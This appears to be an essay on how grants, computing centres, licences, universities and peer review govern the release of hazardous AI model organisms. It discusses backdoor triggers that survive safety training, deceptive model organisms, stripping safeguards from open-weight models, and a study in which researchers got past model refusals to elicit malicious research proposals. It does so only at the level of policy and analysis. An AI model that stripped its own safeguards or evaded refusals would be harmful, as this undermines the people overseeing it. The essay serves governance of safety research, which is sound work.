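A reader of the paper learns that the rate fell from 90% to 85%. With 200 questions, each figure has a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so the safety training may have had no effect. A reader can learn more from the recorded answers because both versions of the model were asked the same questions. If only ten answers changed and all ten became safe, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce a result that one-sided about once in 500 tries. If 25 answers became safe and 15 became harmful, the totals in the paper would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

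Sharing recorded answers also lets outsiders grade them again. This is useful because researchers often use another AI model as the grader, and an unreliable one might count a refusal as harmful because it names a poison. The research group could black out the most dangerous passages, but outsiders then could not check the answers that matter most. Readers also cannot confirm that the answers came from the model the paper describes.

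With the code and training data, other researchers can repeat an experiment by the same methods, which OSTP calls replication. (It calls a result reproducible when different methods also confirm it.) Because training involves chance, the rebuilt model will differ somewhat from the original. If safety training removes the trigger from the rebuilt model but not from the original, the first result may have been wrong or just unusual, and finding out takes several more runs.

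Releasing the code and data used to make a small, weak model can be more dangerous than releasing its weights, because others can use them to train a stronger model. A group that withholds only the weights may think it has been cautious, even though it has published the more dangerous material.

Supervised access is a good way to test this claim because the outsider can choose questions that the authors never saw. The host can also run a different kind of safety training on request. But the outsider depends on the goodwill of the people whose result is in doubt, and access may end when the student who runs the server graduates.

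Outsiders need the weights, or equally deep access on the group's own machines, to study how the model works internally. But the weights don't show how the group made the model, so someone with only the weights might never notice if the group had accidentally included the test questions in the training data. The recorded answers and a supervised test on new questions would probably settle most doubts about the trigger claim without any public release.

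### Harmful uses for ordinary artifacts

One study suggests that the risk extends beyond models that look hazardous. In January 2026, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI models could find harmful uses for the products of well-meant research (*Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*). They picked 51 recent language-processing papers from five areas listed by the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). After the researchers got past the models' refusals, GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote one malicious research proposal per paper. Each model then scored all 153 proposals from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, ease of misuse and technical soundness.

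All three models produced proposals that the researchers considered plausible and harmful. GPT-4.1 proposed using a tool for measuring bias in language models to find biases that nobody would detect, for covert manipulation. That proposal received an overall score of 4.33.

The scores are weak evidence of danger. GPT-4.1's average scores for the three sets of proposals ran from 4.39 to 4.48, while Gemini's ran from 3.54 to 3.79. In one case, GPT-4.1 did not flag that a proposal didn't name its dataset, though both other models did. The models' scores agreed most on harmfulness and less on whether a plan was feasible or sound, which is what a reviewer deciding on an exemption would most need to know. No people scored the proposals, and Hashemi and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is essential.

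The models only simulated the proposed experiments and nobody carried them out, so their feasibility remains untested. The researchers chose the papers for their potential for misuse, so the results can't show how common that potential is. The models could also search the web for other datasets, and the study didn't test what they would have proposed without the papers, so it can't show how much the open artifacts added. If a conference treated every imaginable misuse as grounds for an exemption, authors could withhold a bias test as easily as a model trained on weapons data.

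### Withholding and releasing

The case for releasing models rests partly on letting other groups check the work. Wang and colleagues at Northeastern could show that some older model organisms were poor imitations of ordinary models because they had the original groups' materials. Under managed access, they might have needed permission from the people whose work they were about to criticise. Restrictions also favour researchers at well-known universities, who are more likely to know the person granting access. A false claim that a safeguard resists tampering could also do harm if developers relied on it and nobody outside the group could test it.

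A research group that withholds its model's weights can still release them later, but it can't undo a release. A group that is unsure how dangerous its model is therefore has reason to wait. However, open-weight models improve so quickly that if the group waits, its result about a safeguard may concern an outdated model by the time anyone can check it.

If researchers restore dangerous knowledge that a capable model's developer filtered out, they should not release the model, because release cannot be undone. A mistake could be very harmful, and supervised access preserves much of the scientific value. Irreversibility should matter much less for a very small model with a harmless quirk, where secrecy would mainly deprive other groups of a useful test case.

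## What grants, computing allocations and model licences require

By the time a university group has a hazardous model on its server, it has usually accepted several contracts. The university signed the terms of a grant, the group agreed to a computing centre's rules, and whoever downloaded the original model accepted its licence. A funder or developer can set requirements that no regulation contains, and can change them without waiting for a legislature. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and it has little effect unless somebody notices a breach.

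### Models trained on NIH's genomic records

In the United States, the strictest terms on finished model weights come with access to data rather than with funding. NIH gives its human genomic records only to approved researchers, whether or not it funds them, and their universities sign an agreement on how the researchers will use the records. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes any generative model that these researchers develop from the records, including its weights, as a "Data Derivative". The notice also introduced a temporary pause on sharing such models.

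The label matters because NIH already had detailed rules for derivatives. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who have their own approval, and a collaborator at another university has to apply separately. They must store the weights as securely as the records themselves, and they may not sell them. Approval lasts a year at a time. When the project closes, the group must delete the weights, although it can ask to renew the project instead. A lead researcher who moves to another university has to close the project first, so the model can't move with them.

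The agreement also covers a broader range of harms than an ethics board can. NIH may reject or stop a project with "significant potential to cause harm" to participants, their families, the groups they belong to or US national security. Researchers who discover such potential partway through a project must tell the agency within 24 hours. If a research team found that its genomic model could help someone design a weapon, it would probably have to report this on national security grounds.

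NIH can investigate breaches, but it relies heavily on universities to report their own. A university has 24 hours to notify the agency and three working days to send a written account. The penalty is severe for a genetics department, because NIH can cut off the university's access to all the genomic data the agency controls, not just the dataset involved.

According to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*, the agency had approved 42,292 requests by July 2018 and dealt with 38 violations, or about 0.1%. Some were software errors, and in others researchers published before an agreed date. The low figure is encouraging, but it counts only violations that came to light and predates the rule on generative models.

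In one of those cases, a dataset included someone who had withdrawn from the study. NIH asked the 49 users who had downloaded it to destroy their copies and every analysis based on them, and confirmed that they had (*Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations*, 2018). NIH could do this because it knew who had the files. A group that regrets posting a model on a public hub has no list of the people who downloaded it.

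It would be unwise to copy the deletion rule unchanged for models stripped of their safeguards, because if a group has to delete its weights when the project ends, nobody can later check the result on the same model. Storing the weights in a secure archive would be better.

In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader policy on controlled-access data about research participants (NIH 2025). Public comment closed in March 2026, and the proposal was still under consideration in November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes.

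### Misuse in Horizon Europe grants

The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) tells applicants for Horizon Europe grants to consider whether their methods, technologies or knowledge could cause harm if modified or enhanced, or could be used for unethical purposes they don't intend. If so, the proposal must include a risk assessment and explain how the group will prevent misuse. One suggested precaution is to publish only part of the results.

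Applicants whose work could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons must also declare it in a separate table of security issues. *Guidance note — Potential misuse of research* (2024) suggests a security advisory board for projects that could be misused, whose members would in principle have no part in managing the research.

The self-assessment has a separate checklist for AI. Applicants state whether their system could harm society through "plausible alternative uses", and the checklist gives covert or deceptive AI as an example of a further ethical issue to declare. A group planning a deceptive model organism would therefore have to declare it and plan for risks during development and after deployment. Much of the checklist fits such a project badly, because the Commission wrote it for systems that ordinary people will use. For instance, applicants explain how users will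 know that they are dealing with a machine.

Two ethics experts screen the shortlisted proposals, according to the European Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), a set of training slides. They skip proposals already cleared as having no ethics issues, and those that go straight to a fuller assessment because they involve human embryos or embryonic stem cells. The experts read the whole proposal, not just the self-assessment, so they may catch something the applicants missed. They can also recommend further checks during the project.

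The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), the standard grant agreement for Horizon Europe, requires projects that raise ethical issues to meet any additional conditions set by the ethics panels. The Commission can reduce the grant if they don't. A panel could therefore require a group to keep its model's weights private because strangers might misuse them. An American ethics board would struggle to justify a requirement on those grounds.

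The agreement also has a confidentiality rule that could apply to storing and sharing a hazardous model. Grant holders must keep confidential any material, in any form, that is "identified as sensitive in writing". They may show it only to staff and project partners who need it for the work and have a duty of confidentiality. The rule would cover model weights if someone labelled them as sensitive, but this does not happen automatically when a training run produces a dangerous model.

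Other terms, however, require grant holders to make their best efforts to have their results used, for up to four years after the project. If nobody has used the results within a year, the grant holders must normally advertise them on an EU website. The definition of use includes further research, so a group could probably comply by giving a few vetted colleagues access to its model.

Some Horizon Europe calls let the Commission object when a group wants to transfer its results to an organisation outside the EU and its partner countries. The group must give notice, assess the security implications and wait for the Commission's decision. But this power covers only transfers of ownership and exclusive licences, so a group could need permission to license its model exclusively to one foreign company but not to post it for anyone to download.

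These terms apply early, which is useful for a project that is hazardous by design. They work less well when the danger emerges during training. The Commission tells grant holders to contact it immediately if an ethical issue arises unexpectedly, but the research group has to recognise the issue first.

### What other funders could add

NSF could add its own clause on hazardous model weights while it replaces the guide that contains its grant rules. A second round of public comment on the new version closed on 27 November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School. A short clause would cover much of American academic computer science.

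Since October 2025, the terms of new NIH awards have allowed NIH to end a grant that no longer serves the agency's goals or priorities, as far as the law permits. NIH could conceivably use this broad power against a group that released a dangerous model, but by then the model would already be public. The power also sets no rules for how researchers should handle their files.

Funders that specialise in AI safety could write a more precise condition. AISI funds outside research, as do the philanthropies Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Their staff can often tell from a proposal that a project will produce a hazardous model. They could ask which model the group will start from and where it will keep the checkpoints, and require the group to consult them before releasing the model. Many safety researchers will want another grant from the same few funders,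 so they would have a reason to comply even if the contract specified no penalty.

### Time on shared computers

Fine-tuning a large model can take more computing power than a department owns, so research groups apply for time on shared machines. In the United States, ACCESS allocates time on supercomputers that NSF supports, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot began offering computing for AI projects in January 2024. EuroHPC does similar work for the EU. Britain's AI Research Resource includes the supercomputers Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

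The usual terms protect the computers and the public money that funds them. ACCESS users agree to do only the work described in their approved request, to obey the law and not to get around security controls. A group that received an allocation after openly proposing to remove a model's safeguards could do so without breaking these terms. If it used time awarded for a study of protein folding, it would break the rules, but only by misusing the allocation. EuroHPC is meant mainly for civilian applications, and an academic study of safeguards would easily meet that requirement.

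British rules address the content of the work a little more directly. The policy for Janet, the network that connects the country's universities, bars offensive and indecent material but makes an exception for properly supervised, lawful research. A group that trains a model to produce such material would probably rely on that exception, though it would be hard to identify a supervisor other than the professor in charge.

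Computing centres are well placed to intervene because they receive requests before any hazardous weights exist, often store the checkpoints, and can suspend an account within minutes. But they mostly monitor for stolen passwords, unauthorised uses such as cryptocurrency mining, and jobs that exceed their allocation, none of which shows what a model will do once trained. They would learn more about that by adding a question to the application form than by increasing their monitoring.

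The main weakness of a rule at the computing centre is that it would miss projects that don't need an allocation. A group can fine-tune a small model on a single workstation, or rent a few processors from a commercial cloud for an afternoon. Larger models are more likely to need an allocation, so the rule would still cover a fair share of the projects that matter most. Methods that train only an adapter weaken this link between model size and the need for an allocation, because they reduce the computing power needed to modify a large model.

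Security can weaken when a computing allocation ends. Many centres delete files once a project closes, so researchers first copy whatever they want to keep to a laboratory server or an external drive. That can move hazardous checkpoints from a professionally managed system to one that a doctoral student looks after. NIH and the Department of Energy lead a secure branch of NAIRR for research on sensitive data. A similar facility could hold hazardous weights after a project has finished.

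### How universities classify files

Once the files are back at the university, its data-classification policy determines how well the group must protect them. These policies cover harm as well as confidentiality, but mostly harm to the university or to the people whose information is in the file. Stanford, for example, classifies data as low, moderate or high risk according to how a breach would affect its mission, safety, finances or reputation. The University of California uses four protection levels, based on the damage that unauthorised disclosure or changes could cause.

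A research group's stripped copy of a public model would rank low under the usual reading because it contains no medical records, its loss wouldn't lead to a privacy fine, and anyone can download the original. The same group's spreadsheet of volunteers' names and test scores would get much stronger protection. This ranking would make little sense if the group had added knowledge of weapons to the model. A security officer could cite the word "safety" in Stanford's definition to argue for a higher grade, but Stanford's examples leave the classification of ordinary research data to its owner.

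A university could fix this without a new committee by adding hazardous weights, data and code to its examples of high-risk files. Its existing controls for high-risk files, such as encryption and restricted accounts, would then apply. Its information security office could check whether the research group had these controls in place, but would still depend on the group to classify the files correctly.

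Better classification would reduce the risk of theft and careless copying, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from releasing a model, because the researcher could reclassify it as public, as researchers do with datasets they decide to publish.

### What model licences forbid

A model's licence applies from the moment of download, before the group has trained anything. The terms differ widely.

| Licence | Main condition | Removing safeguards |
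|---|---|---|
| Terms for Gemma models before Gemma 4 | No use for purposes on Google's prohibited list | Forbidden |
| Llama licence, later versions | No use for purposes on Meta's prohibited list | Forbidden |
| Mistral Research Licence | Non-commercial research only | Not singled out |
| OpenRAIL licences | No use for purposes on an attached list | Not singled out |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the legal notices and mark changed files | Allowed |

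Google's earlier terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models, prohibit attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". The terms also cover modified versions, and anyone who distributes one must pass on the restrictions. Later versions of Meta's policy for Llama similarly ban removing "safety measures". If a user breaks the terms, either company can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

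Read literally, these clauses put a safety researcher in breach as soon as the stripped model exists, even if it never leaves the laboratory. They do not distinguish between a doctoral student testing how well a safeguard resists tampering and someone building a tool for fraud. The student is more likely to obey, because universities have lawyers and academics publish under their own names. Gemma's terms limited what one research group released.

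The Mistral Research Licence, which the French company Mistral uses for some of its models, mainly restricts commercial use. A university could remove the safeguards from such a model for a study and share the result with other researchers on the same non-commercial terms. OpenRAIL is a family of licences that developers created to combine open access with a list of forbidden uses, such as harming children or spreading falsehoods to hurt people. Compliance with these licences depends on how people use the model once its safeguards are removed.

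Apache 2.0 is a standard software licence with no limits on use. A group may remove the safeguards from a model under this licence and post the result for any purpose. It must put a prominent notice on any files it has changed. This gives some protection to users who might otherwise mistake a model organism for the original. The group may also attach stricter terms to the modified version.

Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, so the contractual ban on circumventing safety filters applies only to older Gemma models. A group could therefore break its contract by removing the filters from a weaker Gemma model, yet be free to remove them from a stronger one and publish the result. OpenAI's gpt-oss and the research model OLMo 2 are also under Apache 2.0. With these permissive alternatives available, a restrictive licence mainly affects which model a researcher chooses to modify.

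### Stanford's Alpaca

Meta's terms shaped a university's release in 2023. In February of that year, Meta offered the first LLaMA models to approved researchers for non-commercial use. In March, a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The group used 52,000 training examples, which an OpenAI model had generated for less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100. It required far too little computing to need a supercomputer allocation.

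The group published the training examples and the code, and put a demonstration online. It held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also barred commercial use because Meta's licence didn't allow it, OpenAI's terms forbade using its models to develop competitors, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. Stanford soon took the demonstration down because of the hosting costs and weak content filters. Later the group released only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, which people had to combine with LLaMA's weights to get a working model.

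Stanford chose to respect the licence, so it took effect at the right time, before Alpaca's weights were public. However, the licence protected Meta's property and did not cover the data and code, which anyone could apply to a better model. LLaMA's weights had already leaked online by the time Alpaca appeared, and outside developers soon reproduced the project, so holding back Alpaca's weights achieved very little.

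### Whether a developer could enforce its licence

A developer might have trouble enforcing a model licence in court against a university that ignored it. American copyright law protects works with a human author, but a training process sets a model's weights automatically, so it is uncertain whether anyone holds copyright in them. Without copyright, a licence is only a contract, and it would not bind someone who got a copy from a friend or a file-sharing site and never accepted the terms.

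Developers can sometimes enforce their rights without going to court. After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright complaint about a project that helped people download the weights, and GitHub removed it. Websites often comply with such complaints to avoid legal trouble, even if the claim might fail in court. Complaints work against public copies, but a developer can't see what a research group does with a model on the group's own server or confirm that the group has deleted it.

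Universities that break a model licence are the easiest violators to find, because they describe what they did in papers. But a company that sued a research group for showing that its safeguards were weak would look bad and would struggle to prove that it had lost money. More likely, a university's lawyers will read the licence and advise the group to use another model.

### The licences people actually use

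Restrictive licences cover a small share of model downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Models whose licences include an acceptable-use policy, as Llama's does, accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in both 2024 and 2025. Models under licences that allow open use accounted for 54.1% in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025.

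The paper's table shows only a modest fall in open-use licences compared with all the years before 2025, and a similar fall in licences with acceptable-use policies. The text instead describes a steep decline in open-use licences, and a caption adds that licences with acceptable-use policies have mainly replaced them. On the table's figures, contractual limits on use were not spreading, and Google has since removed another by changing Gemma's licence.

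Models without licence information accounted for 17.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 31.2% in 2025. This increase undermines the idea that restrictions will follow a model through later modifications. Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads were of models that developers had modified in at least two successive rounds. If one developer leaves the licence field blank, the next user may never learn of the original model's licence restrictions.

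### Conditions that universities could attach

Universities could also set conditions of their own on research they license to others, as Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) propose in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. A licence would list forbidden uses and require a review by the university before the recipient passed the work on. The recipient would report how it was using the research, allow audits and accept legal liability for any violation. The proposal is about military use and surveillance, and its worked example is facial recognition software, but most of the clauses would also suit a licence for a hazardous model.

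Licence restrictions would suit a hazardous model only if the university knew who had it. A university can't audit thousands of anonymous downloaders. The proposal by Sahoo and colleagues also depends on the office that negotiates licences with companies, which usually has no part in a doctoral student's upload to a model hub. They acknowledge that hubs can't stop people from modifying a model and sharing it elsewhere, and that checking compliance takes staff. They also expect broad restrictions to reduce licensing income.

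Their case for binding powers rests partly on a mathematical model, which adds little support. The model assumes that responsibility becomes harder to enforce as it passes between more parties. With six parties and a 95% chance of coordination at each link, about 13% of responsibility is enforceable (0.95⁵ ÷ 6). Giving one body a veto raises the figure to 100%, but only because the authors assumed that value. They have no data on how often a real veto would be used, obeyed or evaded.

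Sahoo and colleagues say that universities should restrict the transfer and use of research but leave publication free. Yet their sample grant condition would require a committee to review all funded work on autonomous systems before publication. For hazardous models, limiting only transfer and use is more sensible, because a group can publish its findings while restricting the weights by contract.

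Models published by university accounts made up 9.2% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues recorded for 2025, so a change in how universities release models would have a noticeable effect. A permissive licence is fine for most of these models. For the few that could help someone cause serious harm, a university could follow NIH's example and share the weights only under a signed agreement with another institution. The recipient would have to report a leak within a day and delete its copy on request.

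## How conferences and journals review papers that release risky models

Without such an agreement, peer reviewers are often the first outsiders to consider whether strangers could misuse a university's model. Computer scientists publish most of their AI research at conferences rather than in journals. One of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), received 21,575 submissions in 2025 (NeurIPS, 2025).

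### The NeurIPS checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work. Under the call for papers, quoted in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, NeurIPS could reject a submission on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. A year later, a checklist replaced the compulsory statement. The main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) still requires authors to complete the checklist, but not to write a separate section on impacts.

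Question 11, "Safeguards", bears most directly on hazardous models. Authors state whether the paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing high-risk data or models, such as pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. They answer yes, no or not applicable and add a short justification. The safeguards suggested in the accompanying guidance are usage guidelines that users must accept, restricted access and safety filters. According to the guidance, effective safeguards are difficult to provide, and authors are asked only to make a good-faith effort.

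Safety filters are a weak safeguard for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can remove them. The question also leaves out models that a group keeps to itself, even on a poorly protected server, and it mentions data and models but not code. For *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure computer code until the models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They answered "not applicable" because they released none of the models. That is a reasonable reading of the question, but they published their fine-tuning code, and the training data was already available from earlier studies.

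Authors also declare whether their work follows the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. The ethics code recommends controlled use for high-risk models, for example by having users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. It also recommends making weights and source code accessible so that outsiders can examine them. NeurIPS does not rank the two recommendations, so a group could cite the ethics code to support either posting a model organism or restricting it.

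### From a reviewer's flag to a decision

At NeurIPS, several reviewers read each paper, and an area chair oversees them and recommends a decision. The review form has a compulsory ethics question that lists eight categories of major concern, including safety and security. Ticking a category sends the paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers. The conference tells reviewers to tick one only for concerns that would justify rejection if true, and not to also lower the paper's score before the ethics review.

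Reviewers who see a clear problem and don't need expert advice take it straight to the area chair. One of the handbook's examples is a paper that doesn't discuss the dual-use implications of its method. A paper that releases a model with its safeguards removed and never mentions misuse might therefore not reach an ethics specialist. The area chair would either request a revision or recommend rejection.

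The ethics reviewers are volunteers. NeurIPS (2026) asked them to take up to five papers each, mostly between 6 and 20 July. They consider whether the flagged concern is valid, look for other concerns and suggest ways to reduce the risk. They could recommend that a group require people to request access to its model, or that it withhold the weights. In its guidance for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS says that a paper need not resolve an ethical risk completely.

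Ethics reviewers' comments go to the authors, the other reviewers and the area chair. The authors can reply but can't submit a revised paper during this period. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper. The programme committee makes that decision, and in extreme cases the programme chairs, who run the whole process, can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. NeurIPS says it does this rarely, in response to gross violations, and has invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

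If the paper is accepted, the authors prepare the final version themselves. NeurIPS can investigate a breach of its code at any time, withdraw the paper's publication status and inform the authors' universities. However, the handbook does not describe any routine check of the model's page to confirm that the promised restriction is in place.

### How often papers fail on ethical grounds

In 2024, the latest year with a count, NeurIPS reviewers flagged 958 of 17,491 submissions, or 5.48% (NeurIPS, 2024). In 2023 they flagged 502, or 3.77%. The 2025 fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers but not the number of flagged papers, and neither fact sheet reports what happened to the flagged papers.

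*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports outcomes for the datasets and benchmarks track, where reviewers flagged 81 papers. The ethics reviewers confirmed a problem in 31 of these and rated 25 of the problems serious. In four further cases, the ethics chairs recommended rejection or acceptance conditional on specified changes. The track chairs made the final decisions. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds and conditionally accepted a small number.

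Many flags are mistakes. Of the 419 papers flagged in the NeurIPS 2022 main track, 115 had no category of concern attached. The organisers read those 115 and found no apparent ethical problem in 103. From 2023, NeurIPS required reviewers to choose a category. Reviewers flagged 395 main-track papers that year, including 122 for bias or discrimination, 91 for privacy and security, and 76 for inappropriate applications and impact (NeurIPS, 2023). A hazardous model could fall into either of the last two groups, so these figures don't show how many flags concerned one.

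Reviewers also miss problems. The 2022 organisers used keywords such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" to search for papers that reviewers had not flagged. A similar search for papers about removing safeguards would take little effort and depend less on each reviewer's knowledge of the subject, which is uneven. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that growth had brought in many first-time area chairs and that existing reviewers might not be qualified to judge newer topics.

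### Four other conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires an impact statement in every paper. Its template includes a stock sentence for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting, so a group can meet the requirement without mentioning misuse. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to accept a code of ethics, but a separate ethics statement is optional. At both conferences, reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

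ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, so outsiders can count the flags. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 flagged submissions, with the annual count rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Authors withdrew, or ICLR rejected, 1,857 of them. About 26% were accepted, not far below the conference's usual rate of roughly 30%, so a flag from one reviewer evidently does not rule out acceptance.

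The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) requires a checklist that includes a question about potential risks. Its ethics chairs sort the flagged papers to decide which need a full review. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the chairs judged that 75 of 391 flagged papers needed one. The completed reviews found major issues in 27 papers and minor issues in 24, cleared one, and recommended rejecting four. The sorting saves a lot of work because most flags arrive without a justification, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*.

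ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of language research. This standard works less well for hazardous models than for questions a field has already settled, such as paying crowdworkers fairly. If posting models stripped of their safeguards becomes common among researchers, a reviewer could conclude that one more falls within the norms.

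USENIX Security can also reject a paper over its ethics, even though its ethics appendix is optional for 2027.

| Conference | Must authors discuss risks? | Can a paper fail on ethical grounds? | Can release conditions be imposed and checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Yes, in a checklist | Yes, but rarely | Reviewers can recommend them; no routine check of the model's page |
| ICML | Yes, but a stock sentence is enough | Yes, if the programme chairs decide so | Chairs can ask for changes; no routine check |
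| ICLR | No, the statement is optional | Yes, if the programme chairs decide so | Chairs can ask for changes; no routine check |
| ACL | Yes, in a checklist | Yes | Conditional acceptance lets ethics chairs check the final paper |
| USENIX Security | Not for 2027, apart from reasons for withholding files | Yes | The committee can set conditions and checks that promised files are available |

Conditional acceptance gives a conference the most influence over a release, because the authors are close to publication but can still lose it. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) describes it as an option for papers that reviewers would otherwise accept. A chair could withhold final acceptance until the researchers put the model's weights behind a request form, then visit the download page to confirm that they had. It would be much harder to check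 whether they screened requests carefully afterward.

The availability check at USENIX Security tests whether research materials are accessible, so a group that promised to restrict access to its model and then posted it openly would still pass.

### Dual-use policies at Nature and Science

Journal editors have worried about dangerous papers for longer than conference organizers have, mostly in biology. In 2003, editors of leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, agreed that a paper whose potential harm outweighed its benefits should be changed or not published. Nature Portfolio, which publishes *Nature* and its sister journals, lets editors take advice on security risks during peer review and has a group of senior editors who monitor biosecurity cases. The journal's editor makes the final decision. Nature Portfolio expects the risks of publishing to outweigh the benefits very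 rarely, if ever.

Nature Portfolio also has a reporting form on which life sciences authors declare possible threats to public health, national security, agriculture and ecosystems. The form lists experiments of concern, such as making a vaccine ineffective. A language model stripped of its safeguards might count as a threat to national security, but it would match none of the listed experiments. At *Science*, editors refer papers with possible dual-use problems to the editor-in-chief, who can consult outside specialists.

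A journal that wants to withhold details from a paper needs a way to share them with scientists who require them. In late 2011, a US advisory board recommended that *Nature* and *Science* omit details from two studies of bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets. Officials struggled to devise a system for sharing the omitted details. The board dropped its objection after seeing revised papers, and both journals published in full in 2012.

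### Managed access for AI-redesigned toxins

In October 2025, *Science* published a paper with such an arrangement, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and several other organisations. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence encodes a known toxin or part of a dangerous virus. The team used publicly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants with altered sequences that might still work, and then ran the variants through four screening programs.

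The programs missed many of the variants. After the programs' developers wrote patches, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their original function. The team never made the proteins, so it did not establish how many would be toxic. Even so, the published variants and methods could have helped someone look for sequences that still escaped detection.

*Science* normally expects authors to make a paper's data and code available. For this paper, it agreed that the sensitive material could go to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, for managed access. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants state who they are, where they work and how they want to use the files, and a committee of biosecurity experts judges whether they are legitimate researchers with a relevant purpose. Successful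 applicants must sign an agreement covering use and confidentiality before they receive the files.

A request from a company testing its own screening software would be the easiest to judge. A request from a doctoral student at a little-known laboratory who doubts the 97% figure is harder to assess, although the paper needs that kind of scrutiny. The committee is also not fully independent, since one of the paper's authors worked at IBBIS. Still, critics don't need the Microsoft team's permission, which is an improvement on the usual arrangement where authors decide who may check their work.

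Microsoft paid for the long-term storage, and the arrangement includes terms for releasing material that stops being sensitive and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. University groups would find it hard to set up a similar arrangement without outside money. Supervising model weights could also cost more than storing sequences, particularly if applicants need to run experiments on the host's computers. IBBIS relies on the signed agreement to prevent further copying of any files it sends out, as NIH does with genomic data.

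The Microsoft project also had an advantage that most model releases lack, because the screening companies could fix much of the problem before it became public. With an open-weight model, delaying publication would give the developer time to improve the next version but would do little about copies already downloaded.

### When the model is public before the review

All these procedures depend on the authors still having something to withhold. NeurIPS, *Nature* and *Science* all let authors post preprints, which are public versions of papers that have not yet gone through peer review. If a group had posted its paper and model weights in May 2026, the NeurIPS ethics reviewers would not have started work until July. They could have recommended taking the model down, but they could not have recovered copies that people had already downloaded.

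Anonymity makes it harder for reviewers to learn whether a model has already been released. NeurIPS reviewers don't know who wrote a paper and must not try to find out, and searching a model hub for the weights would probably reveal the authors' names. Reviewers may therefore discuss the conditions for a release without knowing that it has already happened. Asking authors confidentially whether they have released the model, and showing the answer only to the programme chairs, would solve this without revealing anyone's identity to the reviewers.

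Authors can avoid the timing problem by leaving sensitive details out of their preprints, as the Microsoft team did. It posted its preprint in December 2024, about ten months before the *Science* paper. Because the sensitive details were still private, the journal could negotiate over access to them. If the preprint had included everything, the editors could only have refused to publish a paper whose dangerous contents were already public.

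### Whether authors act in anticipation

Defenders of conference review reply that it influences researchers long before anyone reads their paper. A group that expects to answer question 11 might decide from the start to keep its model's weights private, so no reviewer would need to object. On this view, a small number of rejections could be a sign of success. The argument is plausible because a rejection can delay a doctoral student by months, while putting a model behind a request form takes minutes.

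Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford started their own ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. Those reviews can take place while researchers are still choosing what to build. But Luccioni and colleagues ran the NeurIPS process themselves, and they give no count of models that a group restricted or decided not to train.

The chairs of the 2023 ethics review noted that the share of dataset and benchmark submissions flagged had fallen from 25% to 11%, and took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The 25% figure is uncertain because it is based on 112 flagged papers in 2022, while Luccioni and colleagues had counted 81, which would make the rate 18%. A change in the mix of papers could also explain part of the fall, and the flag rate across the whole conference rose again in 2024. Flag rates depend on what reviewers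 notice as well as what authors do, so they are a poor measure of deterrence.

Nishi and colleagues tested whether authors change their research after a reviewer objects. They traced rejected and withdrawn ICLR papers to later public versions and read 446 pairs, comparing the passages relevant to each flagged concern. In 217 pairs the authors made no observable change, and in another 153 they mainly changed how they discussed the concern. They changed their methods or procedures in only 76 pairs, or 17%. This category includes changes to who can get the data or model.

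The result probably understates the value of review. Many flags are unfounded, so some of the 217 unchanged papers may have had nothing to fix. The sample leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors may have made changes to secure publication. It also misses safety changes that groups made to their models before submitting. However, some of the 17% may have changed their methods for reasons unrelated to the flag.

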